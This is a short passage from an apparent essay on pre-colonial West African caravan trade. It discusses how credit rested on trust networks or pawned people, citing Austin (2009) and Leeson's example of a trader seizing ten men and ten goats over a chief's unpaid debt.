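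Caravans could still use violence to collect debts even when they gave credit. *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions pre-colonial West-Africa, c. 1500-c. 1900* (Austin, 2009) describes credit in the neighbouring region as resting on networks of trust or on people handed over as security. Leeson mentions a trader who seized ten men and ten goats when a chief couldn't repay a debt. The chief may have gained from earlier dealings with the trader, but the ten men were seized over a bargain they may have had no part in.
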